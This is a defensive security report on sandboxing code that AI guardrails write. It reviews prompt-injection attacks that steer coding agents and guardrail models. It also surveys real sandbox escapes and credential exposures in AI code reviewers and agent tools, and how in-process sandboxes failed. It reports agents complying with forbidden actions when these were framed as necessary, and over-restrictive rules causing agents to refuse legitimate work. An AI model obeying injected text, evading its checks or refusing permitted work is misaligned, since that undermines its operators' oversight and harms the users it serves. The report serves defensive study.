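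Even alongside EHRAgent, the guardrail has its own credentials and log, and it can approve actions. If it serves several agents, one compromise could affect all of them. The objection is stronger when the agent and the guardrail run on the same machine under the same account, because an attacker who controls the agent's code can probably reach the guardrail already. But a guardrail in that position offers little protection against a compromised agent anyway.

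Unlike the agent, the guardrail also produces a verdict that other people rely on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how a developer can prove to outsiders that a particular guardrail ran. The guardrail runs in an enclave, a protected area of a computer that can produce evidence of which program it ran. The paper warns that the agent must not be able to run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, because it could then bypass the guardrail. It suggests restricting the developer's part of the agent to prompts that can't execute. A generated check that ran in the enclave without further isolation would raise the same problem, and outsiders could receive valid proof that the guardrail ran even though its verdict couldn't be trusted.

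### Whether code resists persuasion

Wording has little effect on a check once its code is written. For example, a check that compares two lists gives the same result even if an email tells the guardrail to approve every request. EVOLVE's good results on reworded requests are consistent with this, although every request in that test was risky.

GuardAgent's model, however, reads the log before it writes the comparison, so the email can affect the code it writes. How often a model would follow such an instruction is uncertain. Fu and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 94.8% of 3,000 trials with five models in a simple research set-up. Against two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, they succeeded in 61.3% and 58.7% of trials respectively. The agents resisted many blunt commands but often complied when the same request was worded as routine diagnostic advice. General warnings in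 the prompt had little effect. Explicit rules stopped many attacks but also made the agents refuse legitimate work.

Coding agents are supposed to act on error messages, so a guardrail with a narrower job might resist hostile text in them better, as the results for *GuardrailAgent* suggest. The choice of model probably matters too. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests of 27 models in which the attacker presented a forbidden action as necessary for the task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. A guardrail may run on every action an agent takes, so operators have a reason to choose a cheap model.

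An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the check written before any outside text arrives, as VeriGuard does. An outsider's email then reaches the finished program only as data. The email may still mislead the model that extracts facts for the check, and so cause a wrong verdict, but it can't change the code unless the check runs data as code, as Semantic Kernel did.

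## Have real checking tools been broken into by the code they ran?

Yes, a security researcher has run code on the production servers of two companies that sell AI code reviewers, and attackers have tried to do the same to servers running a guardrail tool. A person wrote the hostile code each time, so these cases aren't direct evidence about generated checks. But they involve the same kinds of software, and in several, the repairs are as informative as the flaws.

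### A reviewer that ran the change it was reviewing

CodeRabbit is a code review tool that developers install on a repository, the shared store that holds a project's code. Whenever someone proposes a change, a model reads it and posts comments. CodeRabbit also runs dozens of conventional analysis tools on the change.

One of these tools, Rubocop, looks for mistakes in Ruby programs. It accepts extensions, which are also Ruby programs, and the project under review can supply its own. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes sending CodeRabbit, a code review service, a change that included such an extension. CodeRabbit had a sandbox but ran Rubocop outside it, so the extension ran on a production server with the service's privileges.

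The extension could therefore read the service's environment variables, which are settings a program receives from the operating system when it starts. They included keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a database password, and the private key that identified CodeRabbit to GitHub, a site that hosts repositories. Customers had given CodeRabbit permission to read and change their code, so anyone with the private key could have copied their private code or replaced the software their projects offer for download.

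Amiet says the key could open a million repositories. That number comes from CodeRabbit's website and probably includes repositories on other sites, so the GitHub key may have opened fewer. CodeRabbit had more than 80,000 installations on GitHub, each covering at least one repository. Amiet tried the key on only a couple of them and stopped exploring the server to avoid disrupting it.

According to Amiet, CodeRabbit was running the extension when it posted its model's review, which flagged a critical security risk in the change. The company's account doesn't mention this, but Amiet published a screenshot of the review. The warning was correct, but it didn't stop the extension from running because CodeRabbit didn't wait for the review before running Rubocop.

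Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a related flaw. Rashidi reports that versions before 1.0.111 could run code from a project before the user had agreed to trust it. EVOLVE likewise runs its checks before auditing them.

Amiet reported the CodeRabbit flaw on 24 January 2025, and both sides published accounts on 19 August. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled Rubocop within an hour, replaced the relevant credentials within three hours, and moved Rubocop into the sandbox within twelve. It found no sign that anyone else had got in. An audit found no other service outside the sandbox, and automated checks now prevent engineers from deploying services outside it.

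Nobody broke CodeRabbit's sandbox, so the case gives no evidence about how strong it was. Giannini and Gill (2025) described the sandbox in *50% faster merge and 50% fewer bugs* in April 2025, after the report was made but before it was published. Gill is CodeRabbit's chief executive, and Giannini works for Google, whose cloud service CodeRabbit uses. The things they list as particularly needing a sandbox include custom plugins for tools such as Rubocop and scripts that CodeRabbit's model writes to check a change against the rest of the project.

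Those scripts are similar to generated checks, because a model writes them for one review after reading code that an outsider may have submitted. Amiet's extension was different because an attacker could write all of it and get it onto the server through a tool's plugin feature, without a model's help. Both need the same isolation. Running the scripts outside the sandbox would have been as serious a mistake as running Rubocop outside it, and an operator with an excellent sandbox could still forget to use it for generated checks.

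CodeRabbit later reduced what code inside the sandbox could steal. *Our security posture* (Gill, Khanna and Loker, 2025) describes a sandbox that can't reach the company's internal network and holds no credentials except a short-lived token for the repository under review. It says an attacker who escaped would find "nothing of value". This overstates the protection, since the sandbox also holds the customer's code, and tools inside it may connect to the internet when they need to.

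In *LLMs Behind Bars*, a set of slides from CodeRabbit, Pai is more cautious and advises operators to assume that data theft is always possible. Pai suggests putting fake credentials in the sandbox and having a program outside it substitute the real ones as requests leave. According to the slides, CodeRabbit starts about 500,000 sandboxes a day, and each takes roughly 0.7 seconds to start. That delay is small for a code review but could matter for a guardrail that has to approve every action an agent takes.

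### Qodo's repeated repairs

*How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes a longer series of flaws in another AI code reviewer, Qodo Merge, which let people adjust its settings in comments on a proposed change. In 2024 Amiet showed that a comment could make the tool reveal an access token for the repository. Qodo responded with a denylist of settings that comments couldn't alter. Amiet bypassed the list, then bypassed it again after Qodo added an entry.

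The denylist failed because the software library that handled Qodo's settings also evaluated small expressions inside them, so an attacker could make the same change in many different ways while that feature was on. Qodo's experience was probably typical. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 command denylists from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

Qodo also ran a hosted version with more than 15,000 installations. In April 2025 Amiet reported that the same feature had revealed a key with administrator rights over one of the company's cloud accounts. Qodo switched the feature off but didn't replace the key. A few months later, Amiet noticed that the library could also load Python files, and used this to run code on Qodo's production server, which still held the same key. Qodo then replaced the key and disabled the library's other dangerous features,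 and by October 2025 it had fixed all the reported flaws.

Qodo's *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* confirms that a researcher found a flaw that allowed code execution and accessed sensitive credentials. The company found no sign that anyone else had exploited it. Qodo told Amiet that the key belonged to a development environment without customer data. Several items in the account had "prod" in their names, but Qodo said these were misnamed. The code-execution flaw matters either way, because the production server had access to customers' repositories.

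An attacker also wrote this code, without help from a model. Qodo's case is less like running a generated check than CodeRabbit's, because Qodo never meant its settings to run programs. It is more useful as a warning about repairs, since an operator who screens generated checks for forbidden words may, like Qodo, block one example at a time while leaving on the feature that makes the attack possible.

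Some similar flaws are probably not public. Amiet wrote in August 2025 that other vendors had never replied to reports and that their products were still vulnerable.

### Evaluators and guardrails that users write

According to Agenta's current manual, self-hosted copies run evaluators without a sandbox by default. Earlier versions sandboxed custom evaluators with RestrictedPython, a package that limits which parts of Python a program can use, but ran them inside the process that served the platform's users. The developers had put numpy, a library for numerical work, on the allowlist.

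*CVE-2026-27952 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, explains that numpy gave evaluators a route to the rest of Python, so any logged-in user could write an evaluator that ran any code they liked on the server. Version 0.48.1 removed numpy from the allowlist, which closed the known route but left the evaluators in the server's process. From version 0.60, Agenta dropped RestrictedPython and changed how it runs evaluators.

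MITRE's *Agenta has Python Sandbox Escape, Leading to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2026), the CVE record, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-6* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, rates it at 9.9. The two assessments differ only on whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. With an in-process sandbox, that depends on whether the sandbox and the server count as one component or two.

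LiteLLM is a program that passes requests to more than 100 model providers. Its administrators can write a guardrail as a Python function that inspects each request or response and allows, blocks or changes it. They can also send the function to a testing service that runs it on sample text. X41 D-Sec's *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* reports that the service's sandbox was a text filter that searched the code for forbidden terms. The security firm got past the filter and ran commands on the server. In the default Docker container, those commands ran as root, the most privileged account.

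X41 D-Sec found the flaw in February 2026 and published it when a disclosure deadline expired on 8 April, before LiteLLM had a patch. According to OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026), the repair replaced the text filter with RestrictedPython, the package that Agenta had already abandoned. RestrictedPython is a stronger barrier than a text filter, but Agenta's experience shows that one unsuitable library can make it ineffective. The entry lists the fixed version as both 1.83.10 and 1.83.11, so a cautious operator would install 1.83.11.

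Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* describes another flaw in LiteLLM, which checked a guardrail's code when an administrator tested it but not when they saved it. Version 1.82.0 applied the same checks in both places, but these were presumably the ones X41 D-Sec had already defeated. The project's advisory rated the flaw 2.1 out of 10, while Red Hat rated it 7.2 on an older version of the scale.

The ratings also raise the question of whether an administrator counts as an attacker. By default, only an administrator, who is supposed to control the system, can add a guardrail to LiteLLM. Red Hat still treats the flaw as important because the guardrail's code could read every secret available to the process.

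Outsiders have tried to get that access. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to the testing service on decoy servers between 15 April and 24 May 2026. Nearly all the requests included a guess at the administrator's key, often a default or similar value. On the first day, 520 identical requests tested only whether the key worked and the server would run code. Attempts to steal environment variables and run commands followed in May. Zenity Labs repeated two of the captured attacks on a vulnerable copy in its own lab, and both worked. Because the targets were decoys, the figures show attempts, not break-ins.

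Attackers have exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, was in a service for validating code, which could run the code it received and didn't require a login. Version 1.3.0 fixed it. The service checked code rather than an agent's conduct, so it is only loosely comparable to a guardrail, but the flaw shows that a step meant to inspect a program can end up running it.

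People wrote the code in all three products, as ordinary users, administrators or attackers. Agenta and LiteLLM are still the most similar to generated checks, because their evaluators and guardrails are small programs that return a verdict. But they had some protection that a generated check lacks, since an attacker needed an account on Agenta or an administrator's key for LiteLLM. An outsider who can influence a guardrail's model through an email or web page needs neither.

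### A precedent in malware scanning

Checkers had this problem before language models. Microsoft's malware scanner used a component called NScript to process JavaScript in the files it scanned. NVD (2017) describes a flaw, CVE-2017-0290, that let hostile JavaScript in any scanned file run an attacker's code on the machine. The cause was type confusion, an error in which a program treats one kind of data as another. CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017) reports that two Google researchers found the flaw on Saturday, 6 May 2017, and Microsoft released an emergency fix the following Monday.

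The attacker wrote the JavaScript, and the flaw was in the component that processed it. Guardrails that replace Python with a smaller language can have the same kind of flaw. The smaller language limits the operations a check can request, but a bug in its interpreter can still give the check access to the host.

The scanner needed high privileges to inspect the whole machine, which made a flaw in it especially dangerous. In October 2018 Microsoft announced that the scanner, by then part of Windows Defender Antivirus, could run in a sandbox. In the announcement, Microsoft cited flaws that researchers had found in the scanner's file-reading code, but didn't name the 2017 flaw. Microsoft said it hadn't seen attackers targeting the scanner in practice.

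Microsoft's engineers split the scanner into two processes. One has low privileges and does the riskiest work, such as scanning untrusted files. The other keeps full privileges and handles jobs that need them, including repairing infected files, so hostile code that takes over the scanning process can't use the repair function to alter files. Both processes use the same data to recognise malware, but neither can change it while running. The scanning process also can't start new scans itself.

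A guardrail could use a similar division, running the generated check in a process with almost no privileges and keeping the power to block actions in another. The guardrail's task is easier in one respect, because the hospital's check needs only two short lists at the start and returns one label at the end. Microsoft had to let the scanning process request parts of a file as it worked, and limit those exchanges so that they didn't slow the computer down.

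According to Microsoft's current documentation, administrators still have to turn on Defender's sandbox themselves by changing a setting and restarting the machine. If the sandbox is off, the privileged process does the scanning.

### Graders that run model-written code

In test-based grading, the code usually does come from a model, and developers have warned about the danger from the start. HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' set of 164 programming problems, came with a program for running models' answers. In *human-eval*, OpenAI strongly encourages users not to run such code outside a robust sandbox. It also disabled the line that executes the code, so that users would read the warning before turning it on. Users still have to choose a sandbox and find out whether it works.

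*SandboxEval* provides 51 short Python programs for testing a checking tool, each imitating what hostile code might do while a grader is scoring it. Nineteen look for information about the machine and its files, 17 try to change files or permissions, 8 try to contact the outside world, and 7 attempt harmful operations such as filling the disk or shutting the machine down. The researchers wrote the tests by hand. They had also asked three small Code Llama models to write some, but on average only 16.47% of the results were valid Python before cleaning.

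The researchers ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff ran untrusted code in a gVisor sandbox as an ordinary user, limited its time and resources, and blocked almost all network traffic. All attempts to make outside connections, gain root access, damage the file system or shut the machine down failed. The code could write to only two directories, and the researchers concluded that no directory offered an easy way to reach the host.

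However, the tests could read Dyff's environment variables, which included keys and network addresses. This led the researchers to review whether the code needed them. The problem was a milder form of CodeRabbit's, because Dyff's network rules would have made the keys hard to send anywhere. The sandbox was still working as intended when the code read the variables, since an operator had made them available inside it. A guardrail's owner could avoid this by starting each check with no environment variables.

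The same communication tests all succeeded on a research laptop, and so did the attempts to restart or shut it down. *SandboxEval* reports anecdotally that some researchers run model-written code on personal laptops with little or no protection, but this doesn't show how common the practice is.

*SandboxEval* mainly finds mistakes in how a sandbox is set up. Its tests include no attempts to exploit flaws in gVisor itself. For many risky actions, the researchers either checked whether the code had permission or tried a harmless substitute. This is sensible on a working system, but it can't prove whether the real action would succeed. The tests are also fixed, whereas a capable model can change its approach after each failure.

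## Why have sandboxes inside the same process kept failing?

Most in-process sandboxes start with an ordinary programming language and try to remove its dangerous features. Languages such as Python offer many ways to reach the same feature, and sandbox designers keep missing some of them. Agenta's evaluator sandbox failed this way in 2026, and similar failures go back more than twenty years. The developers of Python, .NET and Java have all given up on such sandboxes.

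### Python's "padded cell"

Early versions of Python included two modules for running untrusted code, rexec and Bastion. Python's *Restricted Execution* describes a scheme in which a trusted supervisor creates a "padded cell" with limited permissions and runs the untrusted code inside it. The code can reach files and other sensitive resources only through interfaces that the supervisor controls.

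Python's developers disabled both modules in February 2003. *Secure Python* (Lundh, 2006) quotes the change log, which calls them "not safe". The manual refers to "not readily fixable security holes", and rexec was removed in version 3.0, according to Python's page on the module.

Python sandboxes failed partly because the language kept changing. *recec & Bastion ?*, a later post on a Python mailing list, points to features added over the years that were useful to programmers but also gave sandboxed code new ways to escape. One of them let untrusted code get around a rule that it could read files but not write to them.

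### Three years of repairs to pysandbox

A programmer called Tav wrote a small sandbox that hid Python's sensitive attributes (values and functions attached to an object) and challenged Python's core developers to break it. It was soon broken. Victor Stinner, a Python developer, still thought the idea was worth pursuing, so in 2010 he added more protections and released the result as pysandbox. Stinner explained in *Python jails* (2011) that it used an allowlist for Python's built-in functions and a denylist for attributes.

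*The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) describes how pysandbox failed. The first escape came three months after the release. It let untrusted code alter the table where Python keeps its built-in functions, and so tamper with the sandbox itself. Stinner blocked the operations that could change the table, but missed one and had to block that too. More flaws turned up seven months later. In a 2013 security challenge targeting pysandbox, participants found two more in less than a day.

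One of those two convinced Stinner to stop. The sandbox had removed the usual function for opening files, but Python also reads files for other reasons, such as showing the line that caused an error. Untrusted code could use this feature to read files on the host. Removing it would have made Python worse for everyone else, and Stinner could not know how many other functions touched the file system indirectly.

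Stinner concluded that pysandbox was "broken by design". Its security depended on the whole core of Python, which nobody had written to resist hostile programs running inside it. Just two directories of that core held more than 126,000 lines of C.

The repairs had also made the sandbox hard to use. Programs couldn't perform basic operations such as deleting an entry from a lookup table, and Stinner thought pysandbox was no longer practical for anything much more complex than arithmetic. This would be less of a problem for the hospital's check, which only compares two lists, but several companies had asked about using pysandbox for their web applications. Stinner advised putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox, and pysandbox's documentation includes the same advice.

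### .NET and Java

Microsoft and Java's developers built sandboxes into the core of their platforms. Microsoft's .NET Framework had Code Access Security, which gave different permissions to different pieces of code in the same application. When code attempted a sensitive operation, the system checked every caller in the chain that led to it and refused if any lacked permission. This defended against confused deputy attacks, in which code with few permissions calls more privileged code to act on its behalf.

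The design of Code Access Security was sensible, but developers struggled with it. In *Exploring the .NET Framework 4 Security Model*, Dai (2009) called its policy system powerful but hard to use, and even harder to get right. In *Code Access Security*, Microsoft now warns developers not to rely on the feature to contain code of unknown origin, and says it won't issue security patches for escapes. Newer versions of .NET don't include the feature. An operator who used it to sandbox model-written checks would therefore get no patch when someone found an escape.

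Java's Security Manager dates from the first version of the language, when web pages could include applets, small Java programs that a browser downloaded and ran. The Security Manager kept applets away from the user's files and network. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from the project that develops Java, explains that this was feasible because the first version had only eight packages of library code. The developers could therefore put a permission check in front of each sensitive operation.

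The libraries then grew quickly, and in Java 1.2 the developers extended the scheme to all code, following the rule of least privilege. *JEP 486* counts more than 1,000 methods that had to check permissions. Over 1,200 others had to raise their own privileges because the code that called them might have fewer rights. For example, a program with no permission to read files could still ask for the local time, and Java then had to read its time-zone file for the program. Each of these methods was a possible confused deputy, so reviewers had to examine every change to them.

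According to OpenJDK, some permissions also allowed a series of steps that were safe one at a time but dangerous together. The checks were slow too, so Java's Security Manager was off by default. Most of the few applications that turned it on granted every permission to their own code.

OpenJDK deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17 and disabled it permanently in Java 24. Mullan and Buckley recommend isolating Java programs externally, with containers, virtual machines or the operating system's own restrictions.

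Java's experience is weaker evidence than Python's that in-process sandboxes can't be made secure. OpenJDK gives other reasons for abandoning the Security Manager: browsers no longer ran applets, hardly anyone used it, and it could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 list. But escapes were also a known problem. Coghlan (2013), replying to Stinner in *The pysandbox project is broken*, cited the many vulnerabilities in Java's runtime as a sign of how difficult sandboxing is.

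### vm2, discontinued and revived

vm2 is an in-process sandbox for Node.js, the program that most developers use to run JavaScript on servers. It puts a proxy between the untrusted code and the host's objects. A proxy is a stand-in that intercepts each attempt to use the real object, so vm2 can decide what to let through.

Patrik Simek started vm2 to run untrusted code without losing the speed of a single process. He discontinued it in July 2023, after nine years, blaming Node's growing complexity in an open letter. The maintainers faced an escape that seemed impossible to fix, and recent reports suggested that others would follow. Vonblankenburg (2023) notes in *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* that an advisory that month described two escapes that each let an attacker run code on the host. The project's page on npm, the main JavaScript package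 store (*vm2*), then carried a warning to developers not to use it in production.

The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert* lists seven vm2 escapes from 2022 and 2023 and reports that the project resumed in late 2025. In January 2026 the maintainers fixed a new escape with a severity of 9.8, and about a dozen more critical flaws followed in May.

One flaw from May involved a setting that lets sandboxed code create more sandboxes. The inner sandbox did not inherit the outer one's restrictions, so an operator could forbid all modules and still leave a way to run commands on the host (Sinha, 2026, *vm2*). Version 3.11.1 refuses to start if this setting is on while all modules are forbidden. The setting is still available, and the documentation now calls it an escape hatch.

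On vm2's front page, its maintainers predict that people will find new ways around the sandbox, and they urge users to choose stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources. One alternative they list is isolated-vm, which Simek had also suggested in 2023. That library gives untrusted code a separate pool of memory for its objects, but it is in maintenance mode, and its users must update the underlying JavaScript engine themselves.

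Developers still install vm2 despite the warnings. Snyk, a security company, counts about 1.5 million downloads a week, though many of these probably happen automatically because other packages depend on it. The count also doesn't measure how much of the code run inside vm2 is hostile.

### How code finds its way out

These sandboxes used different languages and had different designers, but they failed in much the same ways. The most basic problem is reflection, which lets a program examine its own parts while it runs. A program can look up an object's type, how that type is related to others, or where an error came from. Debuggers and testing tools depend on this. But reflection also connects objects in the same process, so code that holds a harmless object may be able to follow the links to a powerful one. Hiding the powerful object's name doesn't remove the links. In JavaScript, as vm2's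 maintainers explain, even an error can lead back to the functions that build the host's objects.

A denylist fails if its designer misses even one of these routes. An allowlist is safer, but it works only if its author understands everything that each permitted item can do. pysandbox had an allowlist for built-in functions, but untrusted code could still read files because one of the permitted functions read them as a side effect.

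Permitted libraries make this harder because their developers usually assume that the program calling them has full rights, as in Agenta's trouble with numpy. vm2 had a similar flaw. According to its advisory for CVE-2026-47141, its denylist of dangerous modules missed those for monitoring performance and tracing events. These modules watch the entire process, so untrusted code could use them to observe the host application's data without running any commands on the host.

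Even a sandbox without known holes can develop one when the language beneath it changes. OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) describes a vm2 escape that worked only on version 25 of Node and involved WebAssembly, a compact program format that Node can also run. The flaw had a severity of 9.8 and was fixed in vm2 3.10.5. A month later, another escape with the same severity appeared, which used a newer feature that links WebAssembly to JavaScript. OSV's *CVE-2026-47210* (2026) lists it as fixed in vm2 3.11.4. An operator could therefore open a hole by upgrading Node without changing vm2. Staying on an old version of Node doesn't solve the problem, because that version would eventually stop receiving security fixes.

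These mistakes are so serious because the untrusted code and the host share the same memory and privileges. Once code gets past the language's restrictions, it has access to the host program's files and credentials and no second barrier stops it, so, as Stinner put it, a single bug is enough.

Untrusted code can crash a process it shares even if it never escapes its sandbox. Stinner knew of too many ways to crash Python from inside pysandbox, and had begun moving untrusted code into a separate process mainly to keep the rest of the application running. According to vm2's May 2026 documentation, one very large memory request can crash the host process, and vm2's time limit can't interrupt the request. If a guardrail ran its checks in a sandbox inside its own process, a bad check could take the whole guardrail offline.

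### smolagents and code written by a model

Hugging Face's smolagents is a library for agents that act by writing and running Python. This model-written code often runs on the developer's own machine, so smolagents has nearly the same security problem as a guardrail that writes its own checks.

Hugging Face built its own Python interpreter, which loads only the modules on an approved list, limits the number of operations, and refuses any operation that its developers haven't defined. In an early version of the tutorial *Secure code execution*, the company said that it had never seen this interpreter damage the machine it ran on. It also admitted that the interpreter was not completely secure. For example, a model with access to an image library could fill the disk by saving thousands of pictures.

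NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, from July 2025, describes a sandbox escape through modules and functions that the executor permitted. The flaw let an attacker run any code on the host, and version 1.17.0 fixed it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) rates the flaw 9.9, while OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) rates it 7.6. The lower rating assumes that a user has to take some action and that the damage stays within the vulnerable component. Assessors of Agenta's flaw also disagreed about how far the damage spreads.

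CVE-2025-9959 followed in September 2025, with a severity of 7.6. The executor failed to check some of the special attributes that Python attaches to its objects, so code could escape the sandbox through reflection. Version 1.21.0 fixed the flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), the attack requires a prompt injection that makes the agent write the hostile code.

That condition is partly reassuring for an agent that only its owner talks to. It is little reassurance for a guardrail like GuardAgent, because the model reads a log full of other people's text each time it writes a check.

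The repair was incomplete. *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a further code-injection flaw in March 2026 and rates it 6.3 on one version of the severity scale and 2.1 on a newer one. It adds that Hugging Face didn't respond to the report. Kodem's *CVE-2026-4963* lists no fixed version. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* includes another 2026 flaw, in which code in the executor could use a common web library to make the host send requests on an attacker's behalf. Such requests can reach services that outsiders can't contact directly.

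Hugging Face now makes weaker claims about the security of its local executor. Its *Python code executors* says the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and tells developers to use a remote executor for untrusted code. The remote options include a Docker container and several cloud services that run the code on other machines. This is close to Microsoft's position on Code Access Security, although Hugging Face did fix both of the 2025 flaws.

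### PraisonAI's four escapes

PraisonAI, a toolkit for building teams of agents, has a tool that runs Python in a mode called "sandbox" by default. This mode runs the code in a separate process, so it isn't strictly an in-process sandbox, but it relies on the same kind of language-level restrictions. Averlon's *CVE-2026-34938*, Tenable's *CVE-2026-39888*, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2898* (2026) and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47392* describe four ways past those restrictions, one of them in a mode that runs the code directly.

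| Flaw | Severity | What failed | Version of the agent package with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34938 | 10 | A safety check trusted an answer that the untrusted code could fake | 1.5.90 |
| CVE-2026-39888 | 9.9 | The denylist left out attributes that lead from an error to the host's functions | 1.5.115 |
| CVE-2026-40158 | 8.6 | A filter on the program's structure missed an indirect way to read attributes | 1.6.37 or earlier |
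| CVE-2026-47392 | 9.9 | A permitted function led back to the functions that the sandbox had removed | 1.6.40 |

CVE-2026-39888 came from a simple oversight. PraisonAI's denylist for running code directly blocked more than 30 attribute names, but its list for the supposedly safer sandbox setting blocked only 11. The developers evidently knew that the missing names were dangerous, since they had put them on the longer list.

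The separate process in PraisonAI's sandbox did little to limit the damage. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-486* (2026), it kept access to the host's files and network, so code that got past the denylist could read stored credentials and send them elsewhere. A separate process protects the host program's memory, but it protects files and the network only if the operator also removes the process's rights to use them.

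The same OSV entry suggests using one list for both settings, blocking every attribute whose name begins with an underscore, and filtering the program's text. These measures would have closed the known route, but they all restrict Python from within. CVE-2026-47392 got past the patches for all three earlier flaws. Stinner went through the same sequence of patches and bypasses with pysandbox more than a decade earlier.

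### When restrictions in the language are still useful

The main advantage of in-process restrictions is speed. The host doesn't have to start anything, and it can pass objects to the untrusted code directly instead of copying them. vm2's maintainers rate separate processes as medium in speed, and containers and virtual machines as slow. For a guardrail, even a start-up delay like CodeRabbit's could add up. In-process restrictions aren't always fast, though, as the Security Manager showed.

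Sandboxes inside the same process also catch accidents. A model may include a command to delete a file by mistake, or write a loop that never ends. A short allowlist and a limit on operations will usually stop such code, because it isn't written to evade them. A Hugging Face post on smolagents makes this argument for the library's local checks, but warns that running Python locally is never completely safe.

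Restrictions in the language can also produce clear error messages. In 2010 Stinner reported in *Challenge* finding seven vulnerabilities within an hour in what looked like the Python sandbox of App Engine, Google's service for hosting applications. Google replied that it was an imitation that let developers find out on their own machines what the real sandbox would forbid. The real sandbox worked at the level of the operating system, so holes in the imitation didn't put Google's servers at risk.

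Google's arrangement is a good template for a guardrail. The language layer can quickly reject most bad checks and return errors that show the model what to fix, while an outer barrier protects the host from the rest. An attacker then has to break both. But because the language layer works well on everyday mistakes, an operator may start to treat it as sufficient.

vm2's maintainers tell operators not to make the sandbox their only defence. The conditions they give for using it include code from a fairly trusted source, such as plugins by authors whom the operator has vetted, and additional limits on files, networks and resources. A check that a model writes after reading an outsider's email doesn't come from a vetted author. VeriGuard's checks, which its model writes in advance, come closer.

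### Starting with no powers

rexec, pysandbox, vm2 and PraisonAI all began with a complete language and tried to subtract the dangerous parts. A designer can also go the other way, starting with an interpreter that can't reach anything and adding only what the program needs. The difference shows when the designer forgets something. In a subtractive design, the untrusted code keeps a power it shouldn't have. In an additive one, it lacks something it needs and fails, which is annoying but doesn't endanger the host.

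An additive design would suit the hospital's check well, because the check needs only lists, a comparison and a way to return a label. A language with only those features has no file functions to hide and no reflection that code could use to reach them.

A sandbox can also keep all of Python and remove the process's privileges instead. PyPy, an alternative version of Python, had a sandbox that worked this way. As Stinner describes it in *Add a frozendict builtin type*, the untrusted code runs in a process with no privileges, and every request to the operating system goes to a second process that checks it. Reflection is then much less useful to an attacker, because even the most powerful object in the process can't open a file by itself.

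The operator has to decide which requests to allow, and Stinner suspected that this policy would be very hard to write. Coghlan (2014) replied in *Reviving restricted mode?* that the code gets no access to the system unless the host provides it. Stinner's worry is reasonable for a large application that needs many kinds of access, but the hospital's policy could be almost empty.

smolagents shows that a new interpreter isn't enough. It refuses operations that its developers haven't defined, which sounds like starting with no powers. But the code it runs handles real Python objects inside the host's process, and those objects keep their links to the rest of Python. When the executor failed to block one of the links, the code could get out. An additive design therefore has to control the values it hands to untrusted code as well as the operations.

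Coghlan was sceptical of any design that runs untrusted code in the host's process. Even Lua, a small language often embedded in larger programs, was hard to secure there, although it gives an attacker far less to work with than Python or Java. Coghlan trusted only restrictions that the operating system enforces, and he trusted even those only "remotely". The 2017 flaw in Microsoft's malware scanner supports his caution, because the bug was in the component that processed the hostile code.

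## What does WebAssembly isolate, and what does it leave open?

WebAssembly is a compact program format with a simple instruction set. A WebAssembly program can compute but has no built-in way to open a file or contact another machine, so it follows the additive approach that would suit the hospital's check. Its memory isolation has held up fairly well. In the best-documented failures, untrusted code escaped through powerful functions the host had supplied, usually to support a full Python interpreter.

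### How the isolation works

A WebAssembly program comes as a module, and a runtime translates the module into machine instructions and runs it. The module gets its own block of memory and refers to places in it by their distance from the start. If the block is *L* bytes long, an attempt to read or write *n* bytes at position *i* succeeds only when

*i* + *n* ≤ *L*.

A WebAssembly module's loads and stores must stay within the block of memory assigned to it, or the runtime stops the module. The host keeps its own data and credentials outside that block, where the module cannot address them.

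In practice, the runtime may not compute this sum every time. According to its *Security* page, Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, relies by default on the processor to catch any access beyond the block. It also leaves two gigabytes of unused addresses in front of the block, in case a compiler bug turns a large position into a negative one.

WebAssembly also restricts control flow, the order in which a program's instructions run. Every jump or call must go to a known destination of the expected type. The runtime keeps return addresses, which record where to continue after a function finishes, where the module can't access them. In ordinary machine code, attackers often take over a program by overwriting one of these addresses.

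These rules protect the host, but a bug in the module can still do damage inside it. According to WebAssembly's security documentation, an attacker can sometimes misuse calls that look up their destination in a table to run the module's existing functions when they shouldn't run. A safety check with such a bug could return the wrong verdict even if the attacker never escapes the sandbox.

### The import list

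A module can affect the outside world only through imports, which are functions that the host supplies. If the host supplies a function that runs any command, the module can run any command, and the memory checks won't prevent this. To know what a module can do, an operator therefore has to check its import list and what each function on the list does.

Most programs need some access to the system. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of functions that provides it, and Bytecode Alliance's *The Road to Component Model 1.0* lists files, network connections, clocks and random numbers among the resources it covers. According to WASI's documentation, a module starts with "no ambient authority", so it gets no rights just because the user or program that started it has them. If the host grants access to only one directory, for example, the module can't open files anywhere else.

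WASI makes it easy to grant narrow rights, but the operator still has to decide which rights are safe. A host can give a module access to its entire file system, or add its own functions that are far more powerful than anything in the standard.

### Python inside WebAssembly

Languages such as Rust compile directly to WebAssembly, but Python is harder. Willison explains in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* that Python programs can run text as code, so a full interpreter has to be present at run time.

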